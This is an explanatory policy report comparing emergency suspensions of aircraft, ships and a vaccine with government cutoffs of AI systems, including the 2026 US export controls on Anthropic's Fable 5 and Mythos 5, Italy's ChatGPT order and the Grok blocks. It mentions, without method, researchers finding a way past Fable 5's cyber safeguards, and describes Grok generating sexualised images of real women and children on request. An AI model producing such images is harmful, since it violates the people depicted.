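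### How countries accept each other's aircraft

The home state of an aircraft model is its state of design, the country with authority over the company that designed it. The regulator there examines the design and issues a type certificate. The country where an airline registers a particular plane then issues that plane's certificate of airworthiness. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other countries must recognise this certificate if it meets international minimum standards.

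The convention does not oblige a country to accept a foreign type certificate for planes on its register. Countries mostly arrange acceptance through bilateral agreements. Under the EU-US agreement, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated that certification in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency concentrated on the main features highlighted to it as new, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between American and European rules.

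The state of design remains the lead authority after certification. When it finds a fault, it issues an order called an airworthiness directive, which other countries usually adopt. But each country controls its own airspace. Article 9 of the Chicago Convention lets a state immediately and temporarily restrict flying over its territory in an emergency or for public safety, as long as it does not discriminate between foreign aircraft by nationality.

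### Four days in March 2019

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. A fault in one sensor could make the software do this repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with such a fault to the flight manual, and EASA adopted the order the same day. The planes kept flying while Boeing changed the software.

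On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346.

China grounded its airlines' 737 MAX 8s on Monday. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reported that its regulator acted because the two planes that crashed were new and had gone down during take-off, and because it did not tolerate safety hazards. The regulator planned to consult Boeing and the FAA before letting flights resume, according to ABS-CBN's *China orders its airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 Max*. China had about a quarter of the world's MAX fleet, so the order was expensive for its own airlines. But China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival to the 737, which gave outsiders some reason to question its motives.

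The same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data from which to draw conclusions. But its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) also said that Boeing was changing how MCAS used the sensor and limiting how far MCAS could push the nose down. The FAA expected to make these changes mandatory by April.

On Tuesday EASA suspended MAX flights in Europe, including commercial flights by foreign airlines. Its directive, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), cited the FAA's notice and gave the possibility of similar causes as a reason. EASA skipped its usual full consultation and called the suspension an interim step. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, still saw no basis for grounding the plane. More than 40 countries had acted by then, but Elwell said in a statement in Insurance Journal (2019) that none had given the FAA data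 that would justify following them.

On Wednesday Canada grounded the plane, and the United States followed within hours. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that they had been the last two countries still allowing it to fly. The American order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and more precise satellite tracking. These showed some similarities between the crashes, which raised the possibility of a shared cause. The order also applied to foreign airlines in the United States and had no expiry date.

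### Waiting for data

The FAA had more information than the countries that acted before it, but the information was conflicting. The US transport department's inspector general, as reported in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, says the FAA received preliminary flight data on 11 March but struggled to compare it with the more detailed Lion Air data. Early reports about how the pilots had configured the plane also suggested that MCAS might not be to blame.

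Some FAA engineers in Seattle recommended grounding the plane anyway. One engineer's unfinished estimate suggested a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days if nothing changed, according to KION, a local broadcaster. Managers had not reviewed the estimate because the detailed flight data was missing.

If the danger was the same each day, the estimated 25% chance of another crash over 60 days works out to roughly 0.5% a day, or about 1% over the two days between the Chinese and American orders. The two crashes had killed an average of 173 people, so the expected toll was a little under one death for each day the whole fleet flew. The risk was lower by Tuesday because so many countries had already grounded their planes. Even so, a regulator did not need proof of a shared cause to think that passengers should take other planes for a few weeks.

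FAA officials were frustrated that foreign authorities had acted before they had data linking the crashes, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. But those authorities had few ways to get such data, because international rules on accident investigations forbid participants to disclose findings without the consent of the country in charge, in this case Ethiopia. If Brazil had to produce data about the internals of Larkfield's model before suspending it, Larkfield or its home regulator could prevent a suspension by withholding the data.

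### What the FAA had missed

The FAA asked experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities to join its own staff in reviewing how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design on its behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate like this, and the reviewers did not think it unsafe in itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was understaffed, some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the MAX, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

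The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development without updating all the safety documents. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA officials responsible for training did not know what it could do.

European regulators knew even less. EASA concluded that when it validated the plane, nobody had adequately flagged MCAS to it as either new or critical. EASA concentrated on what was new, so it depended on the people it was checking to point out what needed a check. A government would have the same problem if it accepted American tests of Larkfield's model and examined only the features on an American list of concerns.

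The certification was also based on the assumption that pilots would immediately correct the forces on the controls, which the crews in both crashes apparently did not do. The reviewers noted that this assumption did not account for differences in training between countries. Co-pilots at American airlines needed 1,500 hours of flying experience, while some countries required only a commercial licence. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by testing a model's refusals in English and assuming they work as well in Portuguese.

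Even the FAA's emergency order after the first crash relied on pilots remembering a procedure. The reviewers recalled an earlier order, issued after the 2005 Helios Airways crash, that told crews to put on oxygen masks when a warning horn sounded. An FAA inspector was later in the cockpit of an American airliner when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks.

The reviewers recommended that the FAA accept less risk after a fatal crash, perhaps only 10% to 25% of what it normally allows while airlines wait for a repair. They also wanted the FAA to share more safety information, because other countries rely on the state of design to act in their interest. Their chairman, Christopher Hart, added in his covering letter that a complex aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe. His point is a reason to doubt the EU's requirement that the Commission find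 an apparent breach before it takes interim measures against an AI model.

### Separate decisions to fly again

The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, but only for U.S. airlines and aircraft. Other authorities had to make their own decisions, as the FAA explained in its public updates.

EASA, the host authority, had spent more than 20 months on its own review rather than only delaying the home authority's solution. It expanded the work from MCAS to the whole flight control system, audited Boeing and a supplier, and had its own pilots fly the plane. It found that the MAX could fly and land safely without MCAS. It also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the plane's tail controls without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA also restricted some precision landings and obtained a commitment to further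 improve the sensor system.

The EU and Britain each cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, after the United States and Canada, according to TTG. China issued its conditions in December 2021, but its airlines did not carry passengers on the plane again until January 2023. China's order, which was easy to defend in its first week, was much harder to defend by its third year. Relations with Washington were poor and the pandemic had reduced demand for flights, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra delay was due to safety concerns.

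Foreign authorities became less willing to rely on the FAA. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told members of the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects the FAA approved, and that EASA would now be more independent. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-standing lead among regulators. EASA continued to validate Boeing's aircraft under the same agreement rather than replace American certification with its own, but it examined more of them closely.

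### Flags and ports

A ship's home state is its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. The flag state generally has exclusive authority over the ship on the high seas. It must inspect the ship and certify that it meets international safety and pollution standards, though many flag states pay private companies called classification societies to do this.

The law of the sea requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state, but owners can easily choose a flag for its low taxes and light rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have some of the world's largest registers, mostly for ships whose owners are based elsewhere. If a developer's home state depended on incorporation alone, AI oversight might develop in the same way, with small states competing to register companies they could not supervise.

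Under the main shipping conventions, countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports, which provides a check on flag states that enforce the rules poorly. Inspectors can board a ship and examine its certificates. They normally accept valid certificates, but can inspect in more detail if they have clear grounds to think that the ship or its crew does not match them. They can detain a ship that is unfit to sail until its owner fixes the problem, and must inform the flag state. If the port state detains a ship unduly, it owes the owner compensation.

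European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections through the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). In the early 2020s its members carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained the ship in about 4% of them, or around 700 a year. They share the results in one database, so a ship that fails in Rotterdam is likely to get more attention in Marseille. They also rank flags by how often their ships are detained, and inspect ships under low-ranked flags more often. Members can bar a ship from every port in the region after repeated detentions.

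The arrangement leaves the flag state formally in charge but creates a public record of its failures. Governments could publish a similar record for AI regulators without first agreeing which regulators to trust. Detention would be harder to copy, because Larkfield has nothing in Brazil to detain.

### Acting beyond the coast

A ship can endanger a country without entering its waters. On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on a reef off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, while carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil for British Petroleum. The ship was registered in Liberia, belonged to an affiliate of an American oil company and had an Italian crew. After an attempt to refloat the ship failed and it began to break up, the British government bombed it to burn the remaining oil.

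International law was unclear on whether Britain could destroy a Liberian ship on the high seas. Governments answered the question in the Intervention Convention of 1969, which took effect in 1975. It allows a coastal state to act on the high seas after a maritime accident if oil pollution poses a "grave and imminent danger" to its coast or related interests, and major harm is reasonably likely. A later protocol extended it to other dangerous substances. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt.

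The convention also controls how the coastal state acts:

- **Consultation.** It must first consult the flag state and any other affected states, and take account of the views of owners and others whose interests the measures would affect. It may consult independent experts from an international list.
- **Extreme urgency.** If measures cannot wait, it may act without consulting or notifying anyone beforehand. It must then report what it has done without delay.
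- **Proportionality.** Its measures must be in proportion to the damage that has happened or threatens, and must stop once they have achieved their purpose. The factors are how likely and extensive the damage would be, whether the measures would work, and what damage they would cause.
- **Compensation.** If it goes beyond what is reasonably necessary, it must pay for the damage caused by the excess. Disputes can go to conciliation and then to arbitration.

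The convention's factors for proportionality suggest comparing the damage an action is expected to prevent with the damage it would cause, though the convention gives no formula. Suppose a wreck has a 60% chance of causing £50 million of damage, and burning the oil would prevent half of it. The expected benefit of burning is £15 million. By this comparison, burning would be proportionate if it destroyed a ship and cargo worth £10 million, but not if they were worth £20 million and a tug could still save them.

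The duty to compensate makes a government consider the harm to others, which the bank supervisors in Beck and colleagues' model did not do. It could also discourage a poor country from acting in time. The convention limits this danger by requiring payment only for the excessive part of the measures, so a coastal state owes nothing for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

But a power to intervene is of little use to a government that learns of the danger too late. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, another Liberian-registered tanker, lost its steering off Brittany. It drifted for hours while its captain and a tug's captain argued over the terms of a rescue, and the French authorities did not learn how serious the danger was in time to prevent the wreck. The tanker spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. The disaster was one reason European governments strengthened port inspections in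 the Paris MoU.

### The AstraZeneca suspensions

For many medicines, including Covid-19 vaccines, the European Commission grants a single authorisation valid throughout the EU after the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the evidence. As with frontier AI models under the AI Act, a central authority takes the place of national ones. But Article 20 of the medicines regulation in force in 2021 let a member state suspend use of a product in its own territory when urgent action was essential to protect health. The state had to tell the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day. The Commission then had to start a review immediately, and the suspension could last until the review produced a final decision.

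The EU authorised AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine in January 2021. On 7 March Austria stopped using one batch after a vaccinated woman died with blood clots. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine altogether on 11 March. Ireland and the Netherlands followed on 14 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain the next day. Governments ran their own vaccination campaigns, so they could stop giving the vaccine without formally suspending its use.

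Germany had the clearest published evidence. Its vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, knew of seven cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when it would have expected about one. Three of the cases were fatal. The patients also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, which is unusual in someone with a clot.

On 18 March, three days after Germany acted, the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots. But it could not rule out a link with rare types of clot. Among people under 50, there had been 12 cases of clots in the brain's veins, where the agency would have expected between one and two. On 7 April it decided that such clots occurring with low platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect.

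Several countries resumed vaccination the day after the first report. France limited the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany later limited it mainly to those 60 and over. Denmark, which had few infections and other vaccines on order, dropped it from its programme in April.

Age limits made more sense than either a complete suspension or unrestricted use. The German cases amounted to about two deaths per million people vaccinated. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of unvaccinated people caught the virus in a month, and that it killed 2% of infected 70-year-olds and 0.02% of infected 30-year-olds. In that month, the virus would kill 100 per million unvaccinated 70-year-olds but only one per million unvaccinated 30-year-olds. Vaccination protected people for longer than a month, so even young people might benefit overall, but they had much less reason to accept the risk.

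Public confidence in the vaccine fell in Germany and France. After the suspensions, YouGov found that 55% of Germans considered it unsafe, up from 40% in February, and 61% of French people did, up from 43%. In Britain, which had kept using it, 77% still considered it safe. Opinions of the Pfizer vaccine barely changed. We can't tell from these polls how much of the fall the suspensions caused, since people were also reading about the clots, and many in Britain were probably proud of a vaccine developed at Oxford.

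### Why one early action was easier to defend

| Authority, date of action | Information it held | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| China, 11 March 2019 | Two new planes of the same model had crashed during take-off | Whether the crashes had the same cause |
| EASA, 12 March 2019 | The same, plus the FAA's notice of planned changes to MCAS | Whether the crashes had the same cause |
| FAA, 13 March 2019 | Preliminary flight data, satellite tracking, evidence from the wreckage and an unfinished risk estimate | What the flight recorders would show |
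| Germany, 15 March 2021 | Seven rare clots among 1.6 million vaccinated people | Whether the vaccine caused them, and how the risk varied with age |
| EMA, 18 March 2021 | Reports covering about 20 million vaccinated people in Europe and Britain | How the vaccine might cause the clots |

Germany arguably had better evidence of danger than China, because it could compare its number of cases with the number expected, while China had only noticed that two crashes were similar. Both suspicions proved well founded, since investigators identified MCAS as a key contributor to the crashes and the EMA accepted the link with the clots.

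The vaccine suspensions were more controversial because stopping vaccinations was also dangerous. When the MAX was grounded, airlines could use other planes, and passengers who stayed at home were safe. In March 2021 infections were rising in much of Europe and other vaccines were scarce, so an older person who missed an appointment could catch the virus and die. Germany could have kept vaccinating older people while it investigated the cases in younger people, though it had too few cases to be sure what the age limit should be.

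The number of governments that acted was weaker evidence of danger than it appeared. By the evening of 12 March 2019, more than 40 had grounded the MAX, but most were relying on the same two crashes. Germany, France, Italy and Spain suspended the vaccine within hours of one another, and a health minister who kept using it after neighbouring countries had stopped would have been blamed for the next death. If ten governments suspended Larkfield's model in one afternoon, an eleventh would still need to find out how many of them had tested it.

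## What happened when governments cut off AI systems?

Governments have cut off several AI systems since 2023, and the order with the widest effect came from a home state. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and by midnight no one in any country could use them. Host states' orders have had effect only within their own borders, and most have concerned privacy or sexual images.

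### The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software.

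Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to senior officials, and the company's warning led the White House to shut down the models.

On Friday the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, and Lawfare explains that the department can use such letters to avoid the delay of consulting the public on a new rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave either model to any foreign person, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own offices. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against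 a particular frontier model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The firm's lawyers saw some factual basis for using the second provision, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

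It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. But a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they think it lacks that power now.

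The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as a deemed export, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never settle the point.

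The order took effect within hours. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written that evening. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* puts the shutdown before midnight.

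### What each side claimed

The government said it had tried persuasion first. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". In his letter, Lutnick identified the danger as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

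Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the department's testing body. He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order, although they normally review export licence applications.

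Officials may also have been responding to suspicions that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who knew of these suspicions. Nobody has published evidence of such access, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations.

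Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, through which Fable 5 had found a few simple weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same weaknesses when tested on the same material. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

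Anthropic also objected to the standard. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model with a narrow flaw would therefore stop all new releases. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

The two accounts conflict over how much warning Anthropic had. Officials described hours of argument, while a source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody had previously raised a national security threat. Both accounts could be partly right if officials had complained about the safeguards without saying they considered the problem urgent enough for an order.

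Most of the available evidence on the technical question supports Anthropic. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick that its models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. People who spoke to the Financial Times said agencies in Lutnick's department had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch days earlier. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* summarises a New York Times report that some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. But Anthropic ran the comparison of models itself, and the government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot check either.

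The officials still had some reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, and someone had just found a gap in them. On Friday afternoon the officials could not rule out that someone would find a larger one. A short pause might have been reasonable on that evidence if it had done little harm to safety, as when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. But companies were using these models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, so switching them off created safety risks too, as the AstraZeneca suspensions did.

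### Why only Anthropic?

The Commerce Department did not restrict OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same risk. The official added that any future model at that level would have to go through the government before release.

This explanation would justify treating the companies differently if the bypass gave users the abilities that only Mythos had. If it let them do only what GPT-5.5 could already do, as Anthropic maintained, restricting one company's model did little to protect anyone. The official's threshold applied to the model as a whole, but the order was a response to evidence of one gap in the safeguards.

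Anthropic's history with the administration made people suspicious of the difference. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was contesting in court. Sacks denied any connection, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cited the order as further proof he had been right to cut ties with the company.

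Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members asked why the Commerce Department had acted and whether rival companies should expect the same. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they called the action a significant new use of the export powers. A published threshold would have helped the department answer them. Without one, nobody outside the government could tell whether the department was following a consistent policy or acting on a grudge.

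### Allies without access

The order cut off the United States' allies as completely as its rivals. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using or testing Fable 5. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days before the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the consequences.

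Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that export control was a poor tool for the purpose because allied governments should have been using the models for defence at that time. The cutoff also affected businesses whose products sent requests to the models automatically. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most users had a weaker substitute.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) observed that politicians in several countries reacted more to the precedent than to the loss of this particular model. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands.

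Parts of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

### Americans first

Lutnick partly restored access on 26 June. Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Controls remained for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

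The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This made some sense for security, since the department knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But the list left out foreign organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. On the same day, at the request of officials, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government could therefore restrict a release without issuing an order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) identifies the developer as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6.

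Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

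Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The controls also seem to have been meant as a warning to other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process.

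The shutdown lasted 18 days, and it might have lasted longer if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Because it could not, the order also cut off American businesses and agencies, which gave them a reason to want it lifted. If Larkfield verified every user's identity, the US government could cut off Brazil without affecting American voters. It would then have little to lose by waiting to restore access, and Brazil would have to rely on its goodwill.

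### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to cut off ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante used its power under the GDPR to limit or ban a company's use of data.

Ten days earlier, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The Garante could establish its other objections by reading OpenAI's website and trying the service. OpenAI did not tell people that it had trained on their data, and the Garante saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages.

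The order applied immediately, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. The block did not affect people elsewhere, and some Italians got round it by disguising their location.

The Garante did not need to use Article 66 of the GDPR, with its three-month limit, because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time and therefore no lead authority. Any other national authority could have issued a similar order, but none did. In April the authorities set up a joint task force through the European Data Protection Board, whose report came out 13 months later.

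On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before it would lift the order. OpenAI published a fuller explanation of how it used data, gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, and asked new Italian users for their date of birth. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April after a four-week absence. The Garante got these changes without inspecting the model or making OpenAI retrain it.

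The formal case took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million for training without a proper legal basis, failing to notify the regulator of the data leak, and other breaches. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later.

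By then OpenAI had moved responsibility for its European users' data to a Dublin subsidiary, so Ireland had become the lead authority for anything that continued after February 2024. If the same leak happened today, Italy would normally have to wait for Ireland or justify an emergency measure under Article 66.

The annulment does not prove that the original order was wrong, since a court can strike down a fine for reasons unrelated to the emergency. But OpenAI had already lost a month of business in Italy and changed its service before any court considered the case. An emergency order can affect a company even if the authority later fails to prove a breach, so companies need a way to challenge an order while it is in force.

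### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became popular around the world in January 2025 when it released R1, a cheap model that performed about as well as leading American ones. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave the two companies behind the service 20 days to say what data they collected, where they kept it and whether they trained on it.

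The companies behind DeepSeek quickly told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The Garante considered the answer entirely inadequate, and on 30 January 2025 it ordered the companies to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. Like OpenAI in 2023, DeepSeek had no EU establishment and no lead authority.

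The Garante set no end date. Its order applied to the companies' handling of data, not to the R1 model, which DeepSeek had published as open weights. An Italian firm could therefore still legally run R1 on its own computers without sending any data to China.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek with similar questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law. The commission then recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while making corrections, and the company stopped new downloads on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website.

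In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. The data included text users had typed, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending that text on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete what it had sent. DeepSeek put the app back in Korean stores on 28 April.

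The Korean measure was weaker than the Italian order because existing users could keep using the app. But DeepSeek kept cooperating with the Korean commission, which found out where the data had gone. Its cooperation may have had little to do with the regulators' methods. DeepSeek had removed its app from Italian stores before the Garante gave any order, and it may have cared more about South Korea.

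### Ireland and Grok's training data

In Ireland, the lead authority was also the first to act. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is built into his social network X. On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X turned this setting on by default and did not let all users opt out until July.

X has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission was the lead regulator for its use of data. In early August the commission asked the Irish High Court to suspend or restrict the training. It relied, for the first time, on a section of Irish law that lets it go to court when people's rights need urgent protection.

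On 8 August, within days of the application, X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. It had called the order the commission sought unwarranted and too broad. On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent, and the commission ended the case. The undertaking covered X's users throughout the EU and EEA, so one lead authority had obtained in a few days what up to 30 national authorities would otherwise have had to seek separately.

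Ireland has a reputation for delay, but this case is evidence that a lead authority can act fast when it chooses to. X had still been training on the posts for three months before it stopped. X released a new version of Grok five days after the first undertaking, which did not clearly settle what should happen to models already trained on the posts. The commission opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training the following April.

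### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

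On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry relied on rules that require online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, and Grok's images were publicly visible. Malaysia's communications regulator had asked X and xAI for better safeguards in notices on 3 and 8 January. It considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on user reports of abuse, and it blocked Grok on 11 January. The Philippines followed a few days later.

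The blocks targeted Grok's own website and app, but people could reportedly still use Grok inside X, where many of the images had appeared. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on the condition that it could block Grok again if the abuse returned.

British and European regulators acted under laws with much larger penalties but did not cut anything off. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on the 12th, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. But it could not investigate xAI in the same way for images made in Grok's separate app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots.

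The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok and opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It did not impose interim measures. Neither investigation had ended when Indonesia lifted its block.

Ofcom and the Commission were slower partly because they have to give X a chance to answer and reach findings that will survive an appeal. Those findings can change how X operates for years. Indonesia's ministry can block a site in a day without asking a court. That was useful in January, but it also makes the power easy to misuse. The ministry has blocked many other sites over the years, including Reddit.

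X restricted image generation on its network to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures there to show real people in revealing clothes. Three governments in Asia and Europe had already acted by then. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI the same day and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. xAI is based in California, so an authority in its home country did act, but about a week after Indonesia. Outsiders cannot tell which government's pressure led X to change its policy.

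### Comparing the cases

| System and date | Who acted | How fast | What the measure reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | United States, as home state | 3 days after release | Foreigners in law, everyone in practice | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Italy, as host | 10 days after the data leak | Users in Italy | Service back after 4 weeks; court reportedly annulled the later fine |
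| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Italy, as host | 2 days after the first questions | Italians' data | No fixed end |
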